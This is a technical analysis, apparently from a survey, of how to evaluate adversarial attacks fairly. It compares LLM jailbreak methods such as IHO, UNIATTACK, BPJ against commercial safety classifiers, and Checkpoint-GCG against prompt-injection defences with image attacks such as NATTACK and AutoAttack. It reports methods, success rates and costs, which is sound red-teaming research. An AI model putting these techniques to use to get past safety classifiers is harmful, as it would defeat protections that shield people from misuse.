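|---|---|---|---|
| IHO | The target's text | 512 attempts per request, apparently with training queries on top | The attacking model, retrained under the same procedure |
| UNIATTACK | The target's text | One message per request, after pilot attacks | Possibly nothing |
| BPJ | Whether the classifier flagged the message | 660,000 or 800,000 queries, once per classifier | The attack text, found by a new search |

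The three attacks are universal in different ways. UNIATTACK would be the most universal if the same messages worked against every target, because the attacker would then have nothing to tune. IHO and BPJ each use a fixed procedure that produces a new attack for each target.

### IHO on eight targets

IHO trains one attacking model for each target on 60 harmful requests, and is also tested on 40 requests not seen in training. The attack succeeds on a request if at least one of 512 attempts gets a response that the judge scores above 0.8 on a scale from 0 to 1. The table compares IHO with the best of six rival attacks on each target. The defences in the last two rows are forms of adversarial training that perturb the model's internal numbers instead of its text.

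| Target | Best rival, training requests | IHO, training requests | Best rival, new requests | IHO, new requests |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Qwen 2.5 32B | 85% | 88% | 80% | 90% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 92% | 87% | 88% | 97% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B with a detector | 38% | 55% | 55% | 65% |
| Llama 3 8B | 73% | 73% | 72% | 80% |
| Circuit Breakers | 32% | 62% | 25% | 72% |
| Circuit Breakers with a detector | 13% | 35% | 20% | 57% |
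| Latent adversarial training | 22% | 55% | 38% | 45% |
| Continuous adversarial training | 42% | 57% | 45% | 53% |

IHO lost only once, to Jailbreak-R1, another trained attacker, which succeeded on about three more requests out of 60 on the training requests for the undefended Qwen 7B model. The best rival changed from row to row. Best-of-N, which tries many random variations of a request, matched IHO on the training requests for Llama 3 but never succeeded against either form of adversarial training. The pattern that Mazeika and colleagues found in 2024 still held among the older attacks. IHO's much greater consistency is the main evidence in its favour.

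Circuit Breakers is a modified Llama 3 model, so plain Llama 3 serves as the undefended comparison. IHO succeeded on 73% of the training requests against plain Llama 3, 62% against Circuit Breakers, and 35% against Circuit Breakers with a detector added. Circuit Breakers alone did little against IHO, but the two defences together cut its success by about half.

The result depends heavily on the judge's threshold. If a score above 0.5 counts as success, IHO succeeds on every training request for seven of the eight targets and on 98% for the other. At that threshold, the attack could reasonably be called universal. The stricter threshold exists because judges often give middling scores to responses that contain nothing harmful.

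Even at 0.8 the judge makes mistakes, so one of IHO's designers labelled samples of the responses it had counted as successes, without knowing which attack or target each came from. The largest error was for a rival attack, the untrained version of the attacker that IHO starts from. Against Circuit Breakers, its success rate was 36.7% according to the judge but only 11.7% according to the human labels. IHO's rate also fell after correction, most of all against Circuit Breakers, but it stayed well above the rivals' rates in the comparison.

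The Circuit Breakers result is open to a similar doubt because it depends heavily on the judge. On the new requests, IHO led its untrained version by 47 points under the first judge but by only 10 under the second. On the two adversarially trained models, it led by 22 and 30 points under the first judge and by 20 and 25 under the second. IHO's advantage on those two models is therefore better established than its larger advantage on Circuit Breakers.

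### One algorithm, many attackers

IHO also depends on training against each target, which has to be repeated for every new defence. The untrained version succeeded on 17% of the training requests against latent adversarial training and 12% against continuous adversarial training. Training raised these rates to 55% and 57%, so it accounted for most of the attack's success against these two defences.

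Trained attackers transferred poorly between models of very different robustness. Those trained on weakly protected models were ineffective against robust ones, while those trained on robust models did worse than they should have on weak ones, apparently because they had learned to get around defences the weak models lacked.

No single trained attacker is therefore universal, though the training procedure may be. However, the designers chose IHO's settings in trials that included Circuit Breakers, so its results on that defence may be slightly better than they would be on an unfamiliar one.

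GLM-5.3-Flash is a cleaner test of the fixed procedure. It is a commercial reasoning model accessed through an interface with an undisclosed content classifier, and IHO was not changed to suit it. With 128 attempts per request, an attacker trained on GLM itself succeeded on 85.0% of requests, compared with 27.5% for the untrained version and 22.5% for Jailbreak-R1.

An attacker trained on Qwen 32B did even better on GLM, at 92.5%. If the test used the 40 new requests, as the percentages suggest, the difference is only three requests. The IHO paper offers a plausible explanation: attacks on Qwen succeed more often at the start, so the attacker has more successes to learn from. A well-defended target provides little feedback early in training, when the attacker needs it most. Training on an easier model can therefore help, as long as that model isn't too different from the target.

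The designers originally planned to test OpenAI's models rather than GLM, but OpenAI suspended their account during preliminary experiments, even though they had been granted access for this kind of testing. They then decided not to test Anthropic's models for similar reasons. The results therefore cover only one commercial system, and the suspension suggests a practical limit on any attack that learns from many failed attempts.

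IHO may also be some way from the strongest possible attack. Against Circuit Breakers, the suffixes of Huang and colleagues succeeded on 25% of requests, IHO on 62% and the tailored attack of Nasr and colleagues on 100%. The three studies used different requests and definitions of success, so the exact gaps mean little. But the order is consistent with the idea that tailoring an attack to the defence still helps.

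### UNIATTACK's single message

Wang and colleagues tested UNIATTACK on eight commercial models, including GPT-3.5 Turbo, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Pro, with 520 harmful requests for each. It succeeded on 87.17% of requests on average and on more than 96% for five of the models, but on only 35.57% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. That was still a large improvement on the best competing attack, which succeeded on 2.11% for the same model. But the weakest result matters more than the average for a claim of universality, and UNIATTACK failed on nearly two thirds of requests to a model from 2024.

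Wang and colleagues' smaller experiment on two versions of Llama 3 gives better evidence of what safeguards contribute, because the eight companies' models differ in many ways at once. UNIATTACK succeeded 98.07% of the time on a version without safety training and 59.61% of the time on one protected by keyword filtering, safety training and refusal rules. Against the protected version, three of the four rival attacks succeeded less than 11% of the time, and the fourth, which revises its messages over many rounds, succeeded 41.92% of the time.

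UNIATTACK combines several kinds of attack in one message to get past several layers of defence, and this helped. But the layers still stopped about two fifths of the attempts that had worked on the unprotected model.

The claim that UNIATTACK needs no tuning for particular models is harder to assess. Wang and colleagues built its messages through pilot attacks on a DeepSeek model and Llama 3, kept only components that still worked after simplification, and revised the combined messages until they outperformed every attack they were drawn from. If they did this once and used the same messages on every model, UNIATTACK is a fixed attack, although the DeepSeek model and Llama 3 are poor tests of it because the messages were developed on them. But the paper also describes pilot attacks and screening on "the target LLM". If the pilots are repeated for each target, the method selects messages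 for that target, as A³ selects attacks for an image defence.

Wang and colleagues report between 1.01 and 2.81 queries per success, but these figures don't settle the question because they exclude the pilots used to find the messages. Each figure is one divided by the success rate of the finished messages. For Claude 3.5 Sonnet, 1/0.3557 is 2.81.

### Classifiers that answer only yes or no

BPJ has to work against safeguards that return the same result for nearly every attempt, which seemed the problem most likely to stop a black-box attack. Nasr and colleagues gave their search written feedback and a numerical score because, they argue, knowing only whether each attempt succeeded would make the search little better than random guessing. Davies and colleagues used only one bit per query with BPJ, whether the classifier had flagged the message. BPJ therefore belongs to the same family as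 the label-only image attacks of Brendel and colleagues.

The researchers ran the algorithm separately on Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers, which screened conversations with Claude Sonnet 4.5 for biological misuse, and on GPT-5's input classifier, which does a similar job. Both are among the best-tested commercial safeguards. In an earlier public challenge, people spent about 3,700 hours attacking a version of Anthropic's system and found one jailbreak that worked on all the test questions.

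BPJ got past both Anthropic's classifiers and OpenAI's. The attack took 660,000 queries and cost $330 against Anthropic's system, and took 800,000 queries and cost $210 against OpenAI's. The researchers then used questions that the search had not used, and scored each answer by how much prohibited technical detail it contained. With Anthropic's classifiers in place, the average score for non-empty answers rose from 0% to 25.5%, or to 68% with simple follow-up prompting. With OpenAI's classifier, it rose from 0% to 75.6%. The question sets differed, so these scores don't show which classifier is stronger. Both companies reproduced the attack.

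This is strong evidence that an attacker can use feedback in place of knowledge of a defence, even when the feedback is minimal. However, BPJ used about 800 times as many queries as the search attack was allowed for one AgentDojo scenario. The attacker needs to run BPJ only once per classifier and can then reuse the result on new questions.

However, BPJ automated only the part of the attack aimed at the classifier. The model behind each classifier also refuses harmful requests, and Davies and colleagues got round those refusals with a human-written jailbreak. IHO attacked GLM and its classifier together, but nobody outside the company knows how strong that classifier is.

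The search also ran on accounts that the companies had exempted from bans. Hundreds of thousands of queries produce many flags, and an ordinary account would probably have been banned before the search finished. Davies and colleagues therefore recommend that companies look for patterns across many queries as well as judging each message separately. This could cut off the feedback before the attack succeeds, though it wouldn't make the classifier itself harder to fool.

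They also assume that the classifier always gives the same answer to the same message. They did not test their method on highly random classifiers, and Square Attack did badly against image classifiers of that kind.

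## What makes a comparison with a white-box attack fair

Li and colleagues report that NATTACK succeeded more often than white-box attacks on seven of the 13 defences they tested. IHO also beat a white-box attack on all six targets where its designers could run both. Seeing more of the model cannot make the best possible attacker do worse, so these results must come from how people chose and ran the attacks.

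### More access never weakens the best attack

Someone who has a model's weights can ignore them, submit inputs and read the outputs, just as an outsider would. Every black-box attack is therefore open to a white-box attacker too. Write $\mathcal{B}_c$ for the black-box attacks that cost at most $c$, $\mathcal{W}_c$ for all the attacks that a white-box attacker can run at that cost, and $s(A)$ for the success rate of attack $A$ on a given defence. Since $\mathcal{B}_c\subseteq\mathcal{W}_c$,

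$$\max_{A\in\mathcal{W}_c}s(A)\;\ge\;\max_{A\in\mathcal{B}_c}s(A).$$

The best white-box attack is at least as strong as the best black-box attack, but a particular white-box attack may be weaker. If a black-box attack does better than a white-box attack, the one it beat was not the best white-box attack available. Obfuscated gradients can weaken a white-box attack, but so can too few steps or a badly chosen loss.

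A tester who has the weights should therefore run black-box attacks too. AutoAttack combines three gradient attacks with a black-box one, Square Attack. On eight of the nine MNIST models that Croce and Hein tested, Square Attack reduced accuracy more than any of the gradient attacks did, by up to 5.6 percentage points. A tester who had run only the gradient attacks would have overestimated the robustness of all eight.

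The same argument applies when comparing two kinds of black-box access. Suya and colleagues adapted Square Attack to a service that returns only the top class and its score. Their version clearly beat the one earlier attack designed for that setting, but an attack that used only labels mostly did better than both. Since the attacker also sees the label in this setting, the best possible attack must be at least as good as the best label-only attack, so the existing attacks are making poor use of the score.

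The argument has two conditions. The white-box attacker must be able to query the whole system, because having a chatbot's weights doesn't make up for lacking access to the detector wrapped around it. Both attackers' effort must also be measured in the same unit. The inequality doesn't apply if one gets 180,000 queries and the other gets 20 gradient steps.

### Comparing algorithms and comparing access

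A researcher may compare a black-box attack with a white-box one to learn which algorithm finds more adversarial inputs with the same resources, or to learn how much access to the weights helps an attacker. One experiment rarely answers both questions.

The value of knowing the weights is the difference between the two maxima above, both of which are unknown, because a measured success rate is only a lower bound on what the best attack would achieve. Suppose the best white-box attack on a defence would succeed 60% of the time and the best black-box attack 55%, a difference of 5 points. Comparing a weak white-box attack (50%) with a good black-box one (54%) would give a difference of minus 4 points, while comparing a good white-box attack (59%) with a weak black-box one (30%) would give 29.

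NATTACK's comparison with BPDA, the white-box method for defences without usable gradients, has a further complication. The two attackers differ in what they know about the defence as well as in their access to it:

| | Attacker does not use the defence's design | Attacker uses the defence's design |
|---|---|---|
| **No weights** | NATTACK | The search attack on MELON, once told how MELON works |
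| **Weights** | PGD with default settings | BPDA, fitted to each defence |

NATTACK's user had less access to the model's weights and knew less about the defence's design than BPDA's user. This makes NATTACK's results more impressive, but because the attacks differ in both respects, comparing them cannot separate the effect of the weights from the effect of knowing the design. The MELON results show that knowing the design can matter a great deal by itself.

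Nasr and colleagues provide a cleaner comparison for one defence, RPO, which adds an optimised instruction to the prompt to make a language model refuse harmful requests. They attacked it with both reinforcement learning and gradients, using the same benchmark and knowledge of the defence. The reinforcement learning attack had a success rate of 98%, and the gradient attack 96%. Gradients gave no visible advantage, but both rates were so close to 100% that there was little room for one.

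### The winner on one well-studied network

Many people have attacked the adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network of Mądry and colleagues, so it is the best example of how much the choice of baseline matters. NATTACK's success rate of 47.9% left the network with 45.5% robust accuracy, while Li and colleagues' white-box baseline, with a success rate of 46.9%, left it with 46.4%.

Croce and Hein later ran their own attacks on the network. The table lists the results from the weakest attack to the strongest. "Automatic PGD" is their version of PGD that chooses its own step size.

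| Attack | What it needs | Main limit per image | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---:|
| Square Attack | Scores | 5,000 queries | 53.10% |
| NATTACK, in the 2019 rerun | Scores | 20,000 queries | 48.6% |
| Li and colleagues' white-box baseline | Weights | Not stated | 46.4% |
| Automatic PGD, ratio loss, any wrong class | Weights | 5 restarts | 46.03% |
| NATTACK, original experiment | Scores | 180,000 queries by default | 45.5% |
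| Automatic PGD, cross-entropy loss | Weights | 100 steps | 44.75% |
| Automatic PGD, ratio loss, nine wrong classes in turn | Weights | 900 steps | 44.28% |
| AutoAttack | Weights | All four of its attacks | 44.04% |

NATTACK beats the white-box baseline in its own paper but loses to AutoAttack. In a rerun with a ninth of the queries, it also loses narrowly to the white-box attack BIM, which left accuracy at 48.3%. Choosing between two versions of the ratio loss changes the white-box result by 1.75 points, about twice NATTACK's lead over its baseline. Whether NATTACK beats white-box attacks on this network therefore depends on which white-box attack the researcher picked.

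The set-ups differed slightly. Li and colleagues used a bound of 0.031, or 7.9 colour steps, while Croce and Hein used 8/255, or 8 steps. Accuracy on unaltered images was 87.3% in the first study and 87.14% in the second. A larger difference was the number of images attacked, which was 1,000 for Li and colleagues and the whole test set of 10,000 for Croce and Hein. With 1,000 images, chance can move an accuracy near 45% by about 3 points either way, so the gap between NATTACK and AutoAttack is small enough to be due to chance.

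Using only the network's output scores, NATTACK came within about 1.5 points of the strongest attack in the table, which came out a year later and used the weights. On this network, then, an attacker with enough queries seems to lose little by not having gradients. For judging the value of access, this small gap matters more than which attack ranked higher. It is also stronger evidence of NATTACK's effectiveness than its one-point win over a weaker baseline.

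Using scores instead of gradients took much more computation, however. Each step of automatic PGD takes one forward pass and one backward pass. If a backward pass takes as much computation as two forward passes, a common rule of thumb, 100 steps take about as much as 300 queries. Square Attack's limit is 17 times that, and NATTACK's is 600 times. NATTACK failed on 52.1% of the images attempted, and it used its whole query budget on each of those. At the default limit, that makes an average of at least 94,000 queries per image attempted.

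### Equal inputs, knowledge and tuning

When two attacks run on the same images, a researcher can compare their results image by image. NATTACK's lead of one point is a net gain of about ten images. Suppose NATTACK alone broke 15 images and the white-box attack alone broke 5. A split that uneven would be fairly unlikely if the attacks were equally good. But if NATTACK alone broke 55 and the other alone broke 45, the same net gain could easily be chance. Publishing the outcome for each image lets readers tell which case applies and whether the attacks find different weaknesses. If they do, running both is better than choosing one.

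A comparison on identical inputs is still unfair if one attacker has more resources. Suya and colleagues re-examined the ODS-RGF attack, which uses four substitute models to guide its queries. It needed 1,242 queries on average, compared with 2,317 for Square Attack, and so looked like the better algorithm. But Square Attack had used no substitute models. Suya and colleagues gave it the same four by first submitting images prepared on the substitutes and then running Square Attack only on those that failed. The average fell to 117 queries and the success rate was 100%, against 97.7% for ODS-RGF, which suggests that ODS-RGF's original advantage came mostly from having substitute models.

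Tuning is harder to equalise, because researchers seldom report how many settings they tried. One solution is to give the older attack the advantage. Croce and Hein compared one fixed configuration of automatic PGD with the best of six versions of ordinary PGD, chosen separately for each model. Automatic PGD still won on 32 of 43 models with the cross-entropy loss, 37 with a margin loss and 35 with the ratio loss, so neglect of the baseline cannot explain those wins.

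Li and colleagues tuned the main settings of competing methods, then retuned NATTACK for the images it had failed on. They describe no such second attempt for the white-box attacks. That difference alone could explain the one-point gap on adversarial training. On ADV-GAN, NATTACK succeeded 98.3% of the time and the white-box attack 48.9%. A second attempt at the same white-box attack probably would not have closed a gap that large, but a different loss or a better treatment of the gradient might have.

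The test also has to be hard enough to reveal a difference between the attacks. NATTACK and the white-box attacks tied on three defences because both succeeded on every image. This shows that the defences are weak, but not which attack is stronger. Suya and colleagues found that transfer attacks that were all nearly perfect on ordinary networks differed by as much as 30 points on an adversarially trained one.

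### Seconds, queries and passes

Li and colleagues also timed their attack against BPDA, on 100 images and a machine with four graphics cards. These are the average times to find one adversarial image:

| Defence | BPDA | NATTACK | NATTACK with predicted start |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| SAP (CIFAR-10) | 33.3 s | 29.4 s | – |
| Random resizing and padding (ImageNet) | 3.51 s | 70.77 s | 48.22 s |

The black-box attack was slightly faster than the white-box attack on CIFAR-10 but 20 times slower on ImageNet. Li and colleagues attribute the difference mainly to image size, since a query attack has more to search in a larger image. But the two timings also involve different defences, so we can't tell from them how much of the difference comes from size.

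The averages also leave out failures. In the ImageNet test, NATTACK used a smaller sample per round and succeeded on only 82% of images. The 70.77-second average covers only the successes. Li and colleagues say a hard image could take about an hour. If each failed attempt took just ten minutes, the time spent per success would be about 200 seconds. The last column leaves out the time needed to train the network that predicts the starting point.

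Run time depends on the program and the machine. Li and colleagues timed a version of NATTACK that did not submit all the samples in a round at once, though it could have. PGD must finish each step before starting the next. On a large enough cluster, NATTACK might match PGD's run time on ImageNet while still making the same number of queries.

Suya and colleagues argue that attacks should be compared over equal time rather than equal numbers of iterations, as most papers on transfer attacks do, because an iteration of one attack can take far longer than an iteration of another. In their tests, the transfer attack MIDI-FGSM was slightly weaker than another, SMI-FGSM, after 100 iterations each. But MIDI-FGSM ran almost twice as fast and did better when both had 30 minutes per batch of images, so an attacker with a deadline would choose it.

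The best unit for measuring an attack's effort depends on the purpose. An outsider attacking a commercial service cares most about queries, which cost money and attract attention. Forward and backward passes are better for comparing algorithms across laboratories, since they don't depend on the hardware. Training compute matters for attacks that learn, such as IHO. For query attacks, Suya and colleagues recommend reporting local run time alongside the number of queries, and there is little reason to omit passes.

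A comparison can also ignore the resources each attack needs. Nasr and colleagues let attackers use large amounts of computing because they want to know whether a defence can be broken, not how hard it is to break. They argue that a defence that a cluster of graphics cards can break in 24 hours should not count as secure. This is a reasonable way to judge a defence, but it can't show that a black-box attack is as good as a white-box one in practice, where people may choose between them based on the resources each needs.

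### Whole curves instead of one point

A comparison at any fixed query budget can hide the fact that a different attack does better at another budget. Against SAP, NATTACK needed fewer queries than the older NES attack only when the target success rate was above about 80%. Below that, NES needed fewer. Comparisons at 50% and 95% success would therefore favour different attacks, even though both measurements were correct.

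More iterations can even make an attack worse. Suya and colleagues tracked a transfer attack on an adversarially trained network and found that its success peaked after about ten iterations, although its loss on the substitute model kept improving until the end. An attacker who submitted only the last image would have done better by stopping early, but could not have known when to stop.

Each point on the curve needs its own run, because some attacks adapt to their budget. Automatic PGD explores for longer when it has more steps, so its loss rises more slowly at first and ends higher. The result after 100 steps of a 1,000-step run therefore understates what the attack achieves when it is set to run for only 100.

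For language models, the comparison also depends on the threshold, which is the judge's score above which a response counts as a success. The IHO paper gives an example with four responses per request. If all four score 0.49, the success rate at a threshold of 0.5 is zero. If one scores 0.51 and the rest score zero, it is 100%. The paper therefore also uses a measure that averages success over all thresholds and all numbers of attempts, which gives 0.49 in the first case and 0.32 in the second. This measure gives weight to thresholds and numbers of attempts that nobody cares about, but it stops one arbitrary cut-off from deciding the result.

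### IHO against a gradient attack

The white-box rival in *All you need to break LLMs are Black-Box, Adapting, Efficient, Transferable, Harmful* is GCG (greedy coordinate gradient), the standard gradient attack on language models. It uses the weights to search for a suffix that makes the model likely to begin its reply by complying. GCG could not run on the two targets with a detector. On the other six, these were the success rates for the 60 requests that IHO trained on:

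| Target | GCG, threshold 0.8 | IHO, threshold 0.8 | GCG, threshold 0.5 | IHO, threshold 0.5 |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Qwen 2.5 32B | 68% | 88% | 95% | 100% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 85% | 87% | 97% | 100% |
| Llama 3 8B | 53% | 73% | 87% | 100% |
| Circuit Breakers | 0% | 62% | 7% | 100% |
| Latent adversarial training | 10% | 55% | 48% | 100% |
| Continuous adversarial training | 2% | 57% | 5% | 100% |

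GCG is a serious competitor on the three models without an added defence, especially at the lower threshold, but it mostly fails on the defended models. By the dominance argument, better white-box attacks on those models exist, since anyone with the weights could run IHO. Whether a better *gradient* attack also exists remains open. IHO's designers describe no change to GCG for any of the defences and say they generally used default settings for rival attacks, although IHO itself went through extensive trials before the comparison. Nasr and colleagues' perfect result against Circuit Breakers doesn't settle the question, because it came from reinforcement learning rather than a gradient attack.

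Both attacks have a stated budget of 512 responses from the target per request, but this leaves out most of GCG's work. GCG searches for 500 steps, and its designers' usual set-up, as Nasr and colleagues describe it, makes 512 queries at each step, or 256,000 per suffix. The budget counts only the last 512 responses GCG produces.

The stated budget of 512 responses per request also excludes IHO's training queries. The listed settings imply six rounds of 15,360 responses each, or 92,160 in all. That is 1,536 for each of the 60 training requests, three times the stated budget, and checking progress during training takes further responses. Including the final 512, IHO used at least 2,048 per request.

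That is still less than a hundredth of GCG's 256,000, but each IHO query takes more work. A GCG query only measures how likely the model is to produce a fixed opening, which takes one pass. An IHO query needs the model to write a complete response, another model to write the prompt and a judge to score the result. However, IHO can reuse its training across requests, while GCG has to start again for each one. With 10,000 requests instead of 60, IHO's training averages about nine responses per request. Which attack takes less computation therefore depends on how many requests the attacker has.

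The paper's efficiency estimate doesn't resolve this, because it also excludes preparation. IHO needed 11 attempts to reach an expected success rate of 30%, and GCG needed 56. But the compute figures cover only the writing of finished prompts. The paper treats GCG's compute as negligible once its search is over, and it leaves out IHO's training.

The same judge decided whether each attack had succeeded, but IHO had learned to raise that judge's scores, while GCG was optimised to produce a particular opening to the reply. IHO's results were checked for this advantage with a second judge and human labels, but GCG's were not, so it is unclear how much of the gap between the two attacks would remain under either check.

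GCG had one advantage on the 40 new requests, because it could optimise against each one directly, whereas IHO had not trained on any of them. IHO won there too, by 97% to 82% on the smaller Qwen model and by 72% to 0% on Circuit Breakers. These results are good evidence that IHO tests these defences better than GCG does with stock settings, but they don't show that an attacker gains nothing from access to the weights.

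### A better-informed gradient attack

Yang, Stevanoski and colleagues (2025) show in *Auditing Prompt Injection Defenses Before They Reach Users* how much a standard gradient attack can miss. They tested StruQ and SecAlign, two defences that retrain a model to ignore instructions planted in the material it reads. Retraining changes the weights gradually, and the developer can save intermediate versions, called checkpoints. The early checkpoints are easy to attack. Checkpoint-GCG attacks a series of checkpoints in order, starting each search from the suffix that worked on the previous one.

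Ordinary GCG succeeded against SecAlign on only 6% of 50 test cases for one Llama 3 model. Checkpoint-GCG reached up to 96%, depending on the model, and up to 100% against StruQ. Yang and colleagues also gave ordinary GCG as many steps as Checkpoint-GCG had used in total, and it barely improved. An equal budget was therefore not enough to make ordinary GCG a fair representative of white-box access, because it started its search in the wrong place.

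Suppose a new black-box attack had succeeded 40% of the time against SecAlign on that Llama model. It would have looked very strong compared with ordinary GCG, but might have looked mediocre compared with a better-informed attack.

White-box access does not normally include checkpoints, since a real attacker would have only the finished model. Yang and colleagues therefore replaced the checkpoints with blends of the defended model's weights and the original model's public weights, mixed in varying proportions. The attack succeeded in 18 of 20 cases (90%, with a margin of error from about 70% to 97%). Anyone with the two public sets of weights could therefore have exploited the weakness, which ordinary GCG had missed.

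They also used one SecAlign model to find a single suffix that worked on 63.9% of test cases against Meta-SecAlign-8B, a newer model with an improved version of the defence. They did this without access to the newer model's weights. Suffixes from Mistral and Qwen models never worked on it. A comparison would have to classify such an attack carefully, because it is black-box with respect to the target but relies on white-box access to a closely related model.

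Yang and colleagues tested only defences against prompt injection, so their results can't be compared with IHO's. But Circuit Breakers is also a retrained version of a model with public weights, and the blending approach would be a much stronger gradient-based baseline for IHO there than GCG with default settings.

### Judge errors at large budgets

When a judge scores jailbreaks, its mistakes add up over repeated attempts. Suppose an attack never works, but the judge wrongly marks a harmless response as harmful with probability $\varepsilon$. If its mistakes are independent, the chance of at least one apparent success in $n$ attempts is

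$$1-(1-\varepsilon)^n .$$

For a judge that is wrong only once in 200 harmless responses:

| Attempts per request | Apparent success of a useless attack |
|---:|---:|
| 1 | 0.5% |
| 10 | 4.9% |
| 128 | 47.4% |
| 512 | 92.3% |

At 512 attempts, such a judge could make almost any attack look universal. It also hides differences between attacks, since two that truly succeed on 10% and 40% of requests would appear to succeed on 93% and 95%.

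A judge's mistakes are not independent in practice, which usually makes the inflation smaller. Suppose a judge errs on 1% of harmless responses to half of the requests and never on the other half. Its average error rate is 0.5%, but a useless attack would appear to succeed on about 50% of requests instead of 92%. The average error rate alone is therefore not enough to correct a result.

A few scoring mistakes can distort a result. Human checks reduced the success rate of the untrained version of IHO's attacker against Circuit Breakers from 36.7% to 11.7%. The original rate was based on only 65 high-scoring responses, fewer than 1% of the attempts.

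When there were too many positives for a person to read, IHO's designers estimated the share $\hat p$ that were genuine and counted a request with $K$ positives as a success with probability $1-(1-\hat p)^K$. With $\hat p=0.3$, one positive counts as 30% of a success and ten count as 97%. This overstates success if all ten repeat the same mistake, which the designers acknowledge is possible.

Improving the judge enough to solve this problem would be difficult. To keep the apparent success of a useless attack below 5% over 512 independent attempts, the judge could wrongly flag only one harmless response in 10,000. Confirming an error rate that low would require the judge to classify about 30,000 human-labelled harmless responses without a mistake. It would be much less work for people to read the responses flagged for each request until they find a genuine success or have read them all.

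### Testing the universal claim on unseen defences

All 13 defences in the NATTACK experiment existed before the attack did, and Circuit Breakers took part in the trials that fixed IHO's settings. A stricter test would use only defences that nobody had seen when the attack took its final form. It could run like this:

1. The attack's designers state the claim in full: a rule for which defences it covers, the permitted inputs, the outputs the attacker sees, the budget and its unit, and what counts as defeating a defence. For example, the attack might have to come within 5 points of its success rate on the same model without the defence.
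2. They hand over the code, the settings and any schedule for second attempts to somebody else, and change nothing afterwards. If the attack includes a trained model, they report what the training cost.
3. The organisers collect defences that appear after that date, using a rule they set in advance, such as every qualifying paper at certain conferences. This prevents anyone from leaving out the awkward ones.
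4. A person who does not know which defence is which runs the attack from written instructions.
5. A separate team gets the weights, code and papers and builds the strongest white-box attack it can for each defence. It works on the same inputs, may run the black-box attack as well, and records every configuration it tries and the computing it uses.
6. An independent program checks that all inputs stayed within the limits and repeats the successes against random models. For jailbreaks, people who don't know which attack produced a response check the judge's positives.
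7. The organisers publish the outcome for every input, at every budget they tested.

The white-box team's results help interpret the black-box attack's failures. If the black-box attack fails on a defence and the white-box attack succeeds, the defence has adversarial inputs that the black-box search could not find within its budget, and the universal claim is false for that class. If both fail, the defence may be robust. This result still refutes a claim about every defence in the class, but not a claim about only those with adversarial inputs that somebody can find. If only the black-box attack succeeds, the white-box team has missed something and should look again before anyone draws conclusions about the effect of access.

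The number of defences matters more than the number of images. If an attack defeats all 13 defences drawn at random from a class, it could still fail on up to 21% of the class, at 95% confidence. To bring that figure below 5%, the attack would have to defeat 59 defences with no failures, and more if many of them were variants of one idea. An average success rate is not an adequate substitute, because one defence that stops the attack completely refutes the claim.

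In a second round, defenders could read the frozen attack before they build anything. They might find a simple trick that stops it. An attack that won the first round and lost the second would still be a useful test of defences whose designers had not prepared for it, much as AutoAttack was in 2020.
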